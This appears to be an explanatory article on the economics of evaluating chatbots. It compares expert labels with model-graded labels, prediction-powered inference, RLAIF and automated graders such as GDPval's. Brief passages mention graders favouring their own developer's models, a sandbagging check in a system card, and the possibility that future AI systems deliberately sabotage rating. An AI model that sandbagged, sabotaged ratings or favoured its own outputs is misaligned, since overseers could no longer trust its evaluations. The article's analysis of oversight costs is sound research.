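Here s is the spread (standard deviation) of the model's labels, and d is the spread of the gap between the model's labels and the expert's. With experts alone, the variance is σ²/n, where σ is the spread of the expert labels. Model labels cost little, so N can be large and the first term small. The method then has a lower variance than using experts alone if d is smaller than σ. A constant bias does no harm. If a model scored every essay ten points too high, the gap would have no spread, and one expert score would be enough to correct it.

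### The cheapest split

Let m be the cost of a model label and h the cost of an expert label. At the cheapest split, an extra dollar must reduce the variance by the same amount whichever kind of label it buys. One more model label reduces the variance by about s²/N² and costs m, and one more expert label reduces it by about d²/n² and costs h. Setting s²/(mN²) equal to d²/(hn²) gives

n/N = (d/s) × √(m/h)

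In the earlier invented example, a model label costs $0.30 and is wrong 12% of the time, and an expert label costs $20. We treat the expert's label as the truth and suppose that 40 of every 100 chatbot answers are wrong. The model misses 3 of those 40 and marks 9 of the 60 correct answers as wrong, so it marks 46 as wrong in total. Then s is 0.498, d is 0.341 and n/N is 0.084, or about one expert label for every 12 model labels.

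The developer wants a 95% interval of two points either way.

| Protocol | Model labels | Expert labels | Cost | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | None | 2,305 | $46,100 | 40%, plus or minus 2 points |
| Model, corrected by experts | 15,720 | 1,318 | $31,500 | 40%, plus or minus 2 points |
| Model alone | 15,720 | None | $4,700 | 46%, plus or minus 0.8 points |

The correction saves 32%, and its cost includes about $400 for the model's labels on the experts' sample. Using the model alone costs far less, but its narrow interval excludes the true value, and more model labels would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes a similar limit for scores that come only from models. Judge models disagree with each other, which adds an error that extra items can't remove.

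The developer needs only rough estimates of s and d, because the cost changes slowly near the best split. Buying half as many model labels as the best split calls for, and enough extra expert labels to keep the same precision, raises the cost by about 11%. Buying twice as many model labels raises it by about 8%.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives a slightly different split because its model average also includes the answers that experts label. In this example, its formula gives one expert label for every eight model labels and a total cost of about $29,000.

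*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives figures for planning a study when the number of experts is the main constraint. Suppose a study using only expert ratings would need 200 of them, and a model's ratings explain 70% of the variation in the experts' ratings. The study can reach the same precision with 65 expert ratings and 2,000 model ratings, or with 100 expert ratings and 400 model ratings. At the prices above, these options cost $1,900 and $2,120, compared with $4,000 for experts alone. Even with unlimited model ratings, the study would still need at least 60 expert ratings.

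### When the model's labels barely help

The saving depends on the chatbot as well as on the model that labels its answers. Suppose a better chatbot is wrong only 5% of the time, while the labeling model still catches 92.5% of wrong answers and marks 15% of right ones as wrong. Then d is 0.356 and σ is 0.218, so the simple formula needs at least 2.7 times as many expert labels as experts alone would.

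*PPI++* (2023) avoids this loss by multiplying the model's labels by a weight, λ, in both averages. A weight of 1 gives the simple formula, and a weight of 0 uses only the experts' labels. The method chooses the weight from the data, and the result is essentially never worse than using experts alone.

According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), the share of expert labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the model's labels and the experts', given the best weight and a very large number of model labels. For yes/no labels, a developer can calculate this correlation from how often the chatbot is wrong, how often the model catches a wrong answer, and how often it leaves a right answer unmarked. The model in the example could save up to 58% of the expert labels when the chatbot is wrong 40% of the time, but only 19% when it is wrong 5%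 of the time. Expert labels therefore become harder to replace as chatbots improve, unless the labeling model improves too.

Correlations are often low in practice. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, used the same idea to evaluate summaries and answers to questions, and cut the cost by only 7–13%. Even with perfectly consistent raters, halving the cost would have required a correlation of about 0.71. Their raters were inconsistent, which limited the saving further. When they asked raters to edit a summary instead of scoring it, the noise fell by about two-thirds, but each judgment cost $0.40 instead of $0.15.

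Newer models don't always do much better. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences on 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. If each answer in a pair wins half the time, that agreement rate gives a correlation of about 0.37 between the model's choices and the human ones, which would save only about 13% of the human labels. Preferences are partly a matter of taste, so even another person might not agree much more often.

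### Comparing two systems

Developers often want to know which of two systems is better, and by how much. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) applied the correction to differences between translation systems. They used six datasets from the Conference on Machine Translation with human scores for every translation. In each trial they kept between 20 and 200 of the human scores, hid 800 others, and checked whether the resulting interval contained the difference calculated from all the human scores.

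Intervals based only on GEMBA, an automatic score from a language model, contained the true difference about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone. With few human scores, however, the standard test for the corrected difference can find a difference too often when there is none. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test that is less prone to this error but also less likely to detect a real difference.

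A model is useful for comparing two systems to the extent that its score differences follow the human ones. A model that scores both systems too high can still save many labels if it overrates them by the same amount. The two systems should also process the same inputs. Using different inputs raised the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the correction to rankings of many models, where the developer chooses the next pair to compare after seeing earlier results. Most earlier methods assume that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on those results.

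### Choosing which items experts label

Random sampling uses expert time on answers that the model almost certainly labeled correctly. A developer can instead give answers a higher chance of going to an expert when the model is more likely to be wrong. The gap between the expert's label and the model's is then weighted by the inverse of that chance, so the gap on an answer with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. This keeps the score unbiased as long as every answer has some chance of selection. The best chance is proportional to the square root of the model's expected squared error on the answer, and answers above a certain level of uncertainty always go to an expert.

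Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues call their version confidence-driven inference in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024). OpenAI's GPT-4o labels every text and outputs a confidence level for each label. As human labels arrive, a small program learns to predict the model's error from that confidence and sets the chance that each of the next texts gets a human label. They tested the method on public datasets that already had human labels, using 500 of those labels at a time. A gain of 30% in the table means that 500 human labels were as informative as 650 would have been without the model.

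| Quantity estimated | Texts | Gain, selection by confidence | Gain, random selection | Share of GPT-4o-only intervals that contained the true value (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 5,480 online requests | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of words like "we" on politeness | The same requests | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between words like "proven" and agreement that global warming is serious | 2,300 headlines | 103% | 14% | 0% |
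| Share of left-leaning articles | 2,000 news texts | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | The same news texts | 64% | 61% | 90% |

The method needed about 250 to 750 human labels to do as well as 1,000. On the headline task, GPT-4o agreed with people more closely than on the other tasks, yet its labels gave the wrong direction for the link, so agreement is a poor reason to trust a model's labels alone.

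The comparison overstates the value of choosing items by confidence. The version that chose items at random used a fixed weight of 1 on the model's labels, while the version that chose by confidence tuned the weight, so some of the difference comes from the tuning. The largest gains were for estimates of relationships between variables. For the two simple averages, which are most similar in kind to a chatbot's error rate, choosing by confidence raised the gain only from 21% to 30% and from 61% to 64%.

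The 2025 study of cost-optimal evaluation reports larger savings, but its expensive rater was a model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash voting ten times, rather than a person. The cheap rater was a small model trained to imitate Gemini, so the two probably agreed more than a model and a person would. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4's answers beat those of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. To reach a typical error of five points, their active method needed about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have needed, or about 50% on a subset with only the easiest and hardest comparisons. A five-point error takes at most about 100 yes/no labels, so the method saved only a few dozen.

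They also used human labels, on a task that asks whether an answer is correct and supported by its source. Both random and active selection beat human labels alone, but active selection did little better than random. The cheap model's uncertainty didn't vary much between items and predicted the errors poorly. Kim also found modest gains from sorting items into two groups and sampling them at different rates. This reduced the number of expert ratings needed by up to 12.9% when the model was very good on one group and poor on the other, and by barely 2% when the difference was moderate. A developer can therefore start with a random sample of the right size and try active selection later.

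### Where the correction fails

The correction is valid only if the expert sample represents the whole batch. Suppose a developer reuses expert labels from a routing scheme, which cover only the fifth of answers on which the model was least confident. The model overstates the error rate by 20 points in that fifth and by 2.5 points in the rest, or 6 points overall. The developer subtracts 20 points instead of 6 and reports an error rate of 26% when the true rate is 40%. Kim notes that researchers commonly check model judges against a convenience sample, which makes this mistake more likely.

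The model's labels also have to be independent of the expert labels used to correct them, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains. If a developer rewrites the model's instructions until they fit 200 expert labels and then measures the gap on the same 200, the gap will look too small. The developer has to measure the gap again for each new version of the chatbot.

The correction can only make the score match the experts' judgments, including their mistakes. If experts miss 4 wrong answers in every 100, the corrected score will be about 4 points too low, twice the margin in the example.

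A score for one part of the batch needs its own expert labels. If 5% of the answers are medical, the example's expert sample contains only about 66 of them, and the interval for their error rate extends about nine points either way.

The individual labels don't improve. In the example, about 1,900 of the 15,720 model labels are still wrong, and the calculation doesn't show which ones. Chaganty and colleagues found that an automatic metric ranked question-answering systems much as people did, but its correlation with human judgments of single answers from one system was only 0.31. A developer who has to decide whether each answer is safe to show a user therefore still needs a person or a better model to check it. Training also depends on the individual labels. Three-quarters of the wrong labels in the example mark a correct answer as wrong, and a reward model could learn that pattern.

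## How cost comparisons affect what developers adopt

A developer that knows what each protocol costs can use the figures to decide who will review its chatbot's answers. The usual argument for dropping expert review is that a cheaper protocol should replace the experts because it is as accurate as they are, accuracy is what the developer buys labels for, and the protocol still saves money after the developer has paid for set-up and errors. Each step of this argument is open to objection, and the best-known cost comparisons did not involve experts.

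### Two price comparisons with crowd workers

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works like RLHF, except that a language model picks the better of two answers. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared the two methods at Google and estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF: Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with AI Feedback* estimates the cost of human and AI labels from list prices, not actual spending. The human estimate uses Google Cloud's price for classification work, about 11 cents per 50 words. A Reddit post and two candidate summaries total 304 words, so one label costs $0.67. The AI estimate covers a model reading 830 tokens and writing 61 tokens of reasoning, then doing the same with the summaries in the opposite order, because models tend to favor an answer for its position. This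 comes to just under 6 cents at GPT-4's prices, although Google's PaLM 2 made the labels.

How much cheaper an AI label is than a human one depends on how the developer pays for human labeling. Reading 304 words at 250 words a minute takes about 73 seconds, which costs 32 cents at the $16 an hour that Hakimi and colleagues paid on Prolific. Without counting the time a worker needs to decide, the AI label would then cost about a sixth as much as the human label, instead of a twelfth. Lee and colleagues say they left out the training of human raters, the difference between experts and crowd workers, and the cost of setting up the model.

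The other well-known comparison is from *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024), which introduced a fact-checker called SAFE. SAFE splits a long answer into individual facts, and a language model runs Google searches on each one and decides whether the results support it. SAFE cost $0.19 per answer, compared with about $4 per answer for the human labels, which came from an earlier study.

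| | RLAIF | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Item | A choice between two summaries | A long answer with about 32 facts |
| Model's price | $0.06 | $0.19 |
| Human price | $0.67 | $4.00 |
| Ratio | About 12 | About 21 |
| Source of the human price | A cloud provider's price list | An earlier study's payments |
| Left out | Rater training, set-up, expert wages | Development, the researchers' own checking |

SAFE and the human raters agreed on 72% of about 16,000 facts. Wei and colleagues examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. If those 100 are typical, the raters were wrong on at least 21% of all facts and SAFE on at least 7%. The true rates could be higher, because both may have been wrong on some facts where they agreed.

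The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human raters. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) notes that the earlier study restricted its raters to preset Wikipedia pages, whereas SAFE could search the whole web. Raters were following instructions if they marked a true fact as unsupported because the page didn't mention it. When the 2025 researchers gave three people full internet access and took their majority verdict, SAFE agreed with that verdict 84.5% of the time.

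The same researchers built a checker that runs one Wikipedia search per fact instead of five Google searches. It agreed with people more often than SAFE did, cost less than a seventh as much and ran four times faster. If that saving held for the answers Wei and colleagues used, checking an answer would cost less than 3 cents with the model, against $4 with people. At that price, further cuts in inference cost would hardly matter, and the choice would depend on errors and the cost of checking for them.

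### Cheaper labels and equally good chatbots

Lee and colleagues had better evidence for their AI labels than their price. They trained chatbots on each kind of label and had people compare them with a baseline model that had not gone through reinforcement learning.

| | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that people preferred to the baseline's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue that people preferred to the baseline's | 64% | 63% |
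| Harmless responses (baseline 64%) | 76% | 88% |
| Reward model's accuracy, summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Reward model's accuracy, helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Reward model's accuracy, harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% |

The last three rows show how often each reward model agreed with human preferences left out of its training data. The models trained on AI labels agreed less often on every task. Yet people liked the resulting chatbots equally on two tasks, and on the third the chatbot trained with AI labels was less harmful.

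This result complicates the idea that developers buy labels for their accuracy. A developer who compared only the reward models would have paid eleven times more for human labels and gained nothing that users noticed. However, small differences in label accuracy can still matter. When Lee and colleagues improved the instructions to the labeling model, its agreement with human preferences rose from 76.1% to 78.0%, and people then preferred the new chatbot's summaries 59% of the time. Yet the reward model trained on the better labels was less accurate, at 74.2% against 77.9%. Developers choosing training data should therefore compare the finished chatbots.

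That measurement still required three people to rate each of about 2,000 test cases, usually with three responses per case, for a total of about 18,000 ratings. A developer that copies the method without repeating the evaluation assumes the result carries over to its own task. PaLM 2 was judging summaries and short dialogues, where an ordinary reader can tell which answer is better, so the study provides little evidence about medical or legal answers.

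Lee and colleagues also tried a version without labels, in which a model scores each response directly while the chatbot trains. This version doesn't require collecting preferences or training a reward model. People preferred its summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time.

### GDPval's automated grader

OpenAI also trained a model to do the grading that experts do in GDPval, so the two can be compared. Patwardhan and colleagues score a win for the AI's product as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and define the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the gap between their scores. Average agreement was 66% between the automated grader and experts, and 71% between experts.

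A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% on this scale. The automated grader's score is therefore about three-quarters of the way from that of a grader with no information to that of a second expert.

OpenAI collected nine expert comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, and each took over an hour. At the study's median wages, that comes to at least $107,000 per model, unless one expert ranked several models' products together, which would lower the cost. Patwardhan and colleagues say they released their automated grader because expert grading is expensive. They still recommend expert grading and do not consider the automated version a full substitute.

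Someone in favor of replacing the experts could reply that a five-point gap is small, especially when experts disagree so often. At $86 per expert review, avoiding one additional disagreement costs about $1,700, so the automated grader looks like the better choice unless each additional disagreement costs more than that.

The grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed with experts less when it assessed products from capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favor their own responses. If the grader favors its own developer's models, running more comparisons will make the estimated ranking more precise but won't remove the bias. A developer could correct the score with a sample of expert grades for each model, as in prediction-powered inference.

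The 66% also excludes 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't assess them reliably. Some needed internet access and three needed programming languages other than Python. A developer that switched to the automated grader would have to drop those tasks or keep paying experts to grade them.

### A rule that considers cost last

*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of OpenAI's HealthBench, shows how a cost comparison can be part of a sensible choice. HealthBench grades medical answers against rubrics. The Japanese researchers tested nine models as graders against reference labels from physicians, on 997 rubric items from 77 cases. Their rule works in this order:

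1. Drop any model that gives unreadable output on more than 1% of items after ten retries, gets cut off on more than 1%, or agrees with itself on fewer than 90% of items over three gradings.
2. Keep the models whose accuracy is not inferior.
3. From those, choose one that the lab can run itself, or otherwise the cheapest commercial model per judgment.
4. If the grader comes from the same developer as a model under test, also report that model's rank under a second grader.

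Developers choose between graders on price only when the graders are already good enough. The last step addresses the problem OpenAI saw in GDPval, but adds the cost of running a second grader.

The researchers also chose a fair standard for "good enough": the score of 0.756 for agreement between their two physicians, where 1 is perfect. The physicians matched the final reference labels more closely, with scores of 0.858 and 0.898, but those labels were made by settling disagreements between the same two physicians. The higher scores would therefore be a misleading standard for a model, which had no part in setting the labels.

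Matching two physicians who often disagree is a modest achievement for a model. A vote among more physicians would set a higher standard, but testing whether the model meets it would cost more.

### What a label is for besides accuracy

Developers also want some labels to be independent of the model being judged. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and two graders each label 95% of the answers correctly. The first grader accepts 5 wrong answers and rejects 45 correct ones. The second shares the chatbot's misconceptions, so it accepts 50 wrong answers but makes no other mistakes. The graders are equally accurate and could easily have the same price, but the second hides half of the chatbot's errors, the half the developer most needs to know about.

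A grader from another company's model may reduce the overlap. It is much cheaper than an expert, and it is the obvious response to the claim that independence requires a person. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) takes this approach with HealthBench, grading the same results with three strong models from different families. Its researchers say they know of no earlier systematic study of how HealthBench results vary with the grader. People have therefore been using the benchmark's recommended grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without knowing how much that choice affects the results.

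Some shared misconceptions will remain after the change, and measuring how many requires labels from people who didn't use any of the models.

Jain and colleagues give three reasons to keep people involved even as AI raters improve. People may still notice weaknesses that AI raters share, and people and AI raters together may be harder for a model in training to exploit. Human values change, so developers have to keep asking people what they want. Future AI systems might also deliberately sabotage the rating process, and people have much more experience guarding against sabotage by other people than by AI.

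Labels that depend on people's values limit the claim that a model could be as accurate as people on every label. If a label records which answer people prefer, their preference is correct by definition, and a model can only predict it. A good prediction may be enough for most items, but people's preferences about something new can't be in the model's training data, so the developer has to ask them at least once.

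### Whether the saving survives set-up

Large jobs often still save money after set-up costs. With the hypothetical $15,000 set-up cost used earlier, a developer saving 61 cents per label, as Lee and colleagues estimate, would recover the money after about 25,000 labels. An automated grader that saves $100,000 for each model tested would recover its set-up cost with the first model.

Maintaining a model grader is a recurring cost. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises developers to calibrate model graders closely against human experts, and to do so frequently for research reports, whose quality is partly a matter of judgment.

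Automated scoring can produce very large errors. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found several problems, including a check that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. After Anthropic fixed the problems and ran the model with a less restrictive setup, the score rose to 95%, though the new setup may explain part of the increase. One person found the faults by looking closely, and the wrong score could have misled anyone judging what the model could do.

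Anthropic's policy is not to accept a score until someone has examined the evaluation and read some transcripts, which are the full records of what the model did. This takes some expert time for each evaluation, but much less than having experts grade every answer.

If the cheaper protocol is accurate, sufficiently independent and cheaper overall, that supports cutting expert review down to a regular audit, but not ending it. The developer knows that the protocol is accurate only because experts checked it, and the next chatbot or grader could change the result. At the earlier price of $40 per label, an audit of 300 labels costs $12,000 per model version, about a ninth of what expert grading costs for GDPval.

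But the same reasoning can lead developers to cut audits. After several audits find nothing, the $12,000 looks like waste to someone comparing budgets. A developer can guard against this by deciding in advance how many audited labels each release requires, so that a good record doesn't become a reason to stop auditing.

### What developers say about their graders

Developers cite cost as a reason for using models as graders, but usually alongside other reasons. Anthropic recommends program-based checks where possible, model graders where necessary, and human graders "judiciously" for additional validation. It calls human judgment the gold standard but says it is expensive, slow and requires experts. Once a grading system is robust, Anthropic considers occasional human review sufficient. It reserves systematic human studies for calibrating model graders and for subjective questions, and says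 such studies need human experts in law, finance and healthcare.

| Developer | What it does or recommends | Reason it gives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GDPval | Experts as the main graders, with an automated grader as a proxy | Expert grading is expensive, but the automated grader has limitations |
| Anthropic, advice on agents | Programs first, then models, with people for calibration | Human grading is expensive and slow |
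| Google DeepMind, fact-checking study | A model for confident labels, people for the rest | The mixture is more accurate than either alone |

System cards, the reports that developers publish when they release a model, tend to describe the method without justifying it. thezvi's commentary *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's system card for that model on tests for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and ran a "lightweight model-graded evaluation" on them. In the quoted passage, Anthropic gives no reason for using a model to grade them.

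If a person needed half an hour per transcript, 1,000 transcripts would take 500 hours and, at $100 an hour, cost $50,000. A company of Anthropic's size could easily pay that, so time was probably a bigger obstacle than money. But this is a guess, and Anthropic may also have thought that a model would do the job better.

*When Rubrics Fail* reports that the makers of HealthBench Professional, a related medical test, recommend GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort as the grader. They may have chosen low effort because it uses fewer tokens and so costs less, or because they found that more reasoning didn't improve the grades.

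Lambert writes that cheap AI feedback let people who could not have afforded human labels experiment with RLHF methods, and that RLAIF has become a default method. He expects projects that start with AI feedback to add human feedback as they grow. Researchers have not fully established where AI feedback works better than human feedback, so developers seem to have adopted it for its price before anyone fully understood its limits.

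### Changes in the rater workforce

Layoffs at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show why it is difficult to connect cost comparisons with jobs. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off at least 500 people from its data annotation team, about a third of the total. xAI told staff that it was cutting back on generalist tutors and expanding its team of specialists. It did not say that a model was taking over the generalists' work, though an observer might reasonably suspect this, since models match generalists on many simple tasks.

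In the same month, Wired reported that more than 200 contractors who evaluated Google's AI products through GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company, had lost their jobs. Wired had also seen internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using its raters' work to train a system to rate answers automatically. That is stronger evidence of automation than in xAI's case, but it doesn't show that the system caused these layoffs. The workers were also in a dispute over pay and conditions, and some believed that this was why they had lost their jobs.

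The reported shift towards experts on Prolific may have happened because developers are replacing generalists with models, or because they need more experts now that chatbots answer harder questions. Both could be true, and a count of raters by qualification can't distinguish between them.

### Checking more answers or employing fewer people

Supporters of cheap review think it will lead developers to check far more answers. In the earlier invented example, $20,000 buys 1,000 labels from unassisted experts or about 6,000 from assisted non-experts. If two answers in every thousand are dangerous, the experts will see about two dangerous answers and the non-experts about 12. Even if the non-experts miss a quarter of those, they will find about nine.

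The larger sample also produces more false alarms. If the non-experts wrongly mark 5% of safe answers as dangerous, experts would have to recheck about 300 answers, at a cost of $6,000. That brings the total to $26,000, which is still a good price for finding nine dangerous answers instead of two. With the model alone, $20,000 buys about 67,000 labels, and the same rate of false alarms would send more than 3,300 answers to experts, at a cost of about $66,000. If every alarm needs confirmation, the developer would have to pay that or check fewer answers.

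Anthropic points to a related benefit of automated tests, which can run on every change to the software. Nobody would pay experts to regrade after each change, so without the model there would be no label. McAleese and colleagues' critic likewise found faults in answers that a first rater had marked as flawless.

Critics of cost tests, by contrast, expect them to favor removing the assisted non-expert once the model alone matches her accuracy. Her $3.00 per label would then remove no errors, so removing her would save money however much an error costs. Each improvement in the model brings that point closer.

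Jain and colleagues accept this conclusion as far as accuracy goes. If AI working alone consistently does better than people working with AI, they write, there is "little rationale for retaining humans in most decision-making loops". They call this the default trajectory and mean it as a warning. They present research on how people and AI can complement each other as one of the few technical ways to prevent it. Their remark covers all kinds of decisions, not only labeling, and includes those for which the EU's AI Act requires human oversight.

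That remark is in some tension with their other reasons for keeping people involved. Someone worried about sabotage or changing values has a reason to keep human raters even when the raters don't improve average accuracy on today's items. The remark fits better with decisions where only accuracy matters.

A cost comparison can include the value of independent review if someone puts a price on it. Suppose a blind spot shared by the chatbot and its grader could let a dangerous fault into a release, at a cost of $50 million. Experts who have seen no AI output could audit 1,000 answers for $40,000. The audit pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such a release by more than 0.08 percentage points. But nobody knows what that chance is or how much an audit would lower it, and leaving the risk out of the calculation amounts to setting it to zero. Jain and colleagues expect the measurement to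 get harder, because developers will struggle to collect expert reference labels as AI improves.
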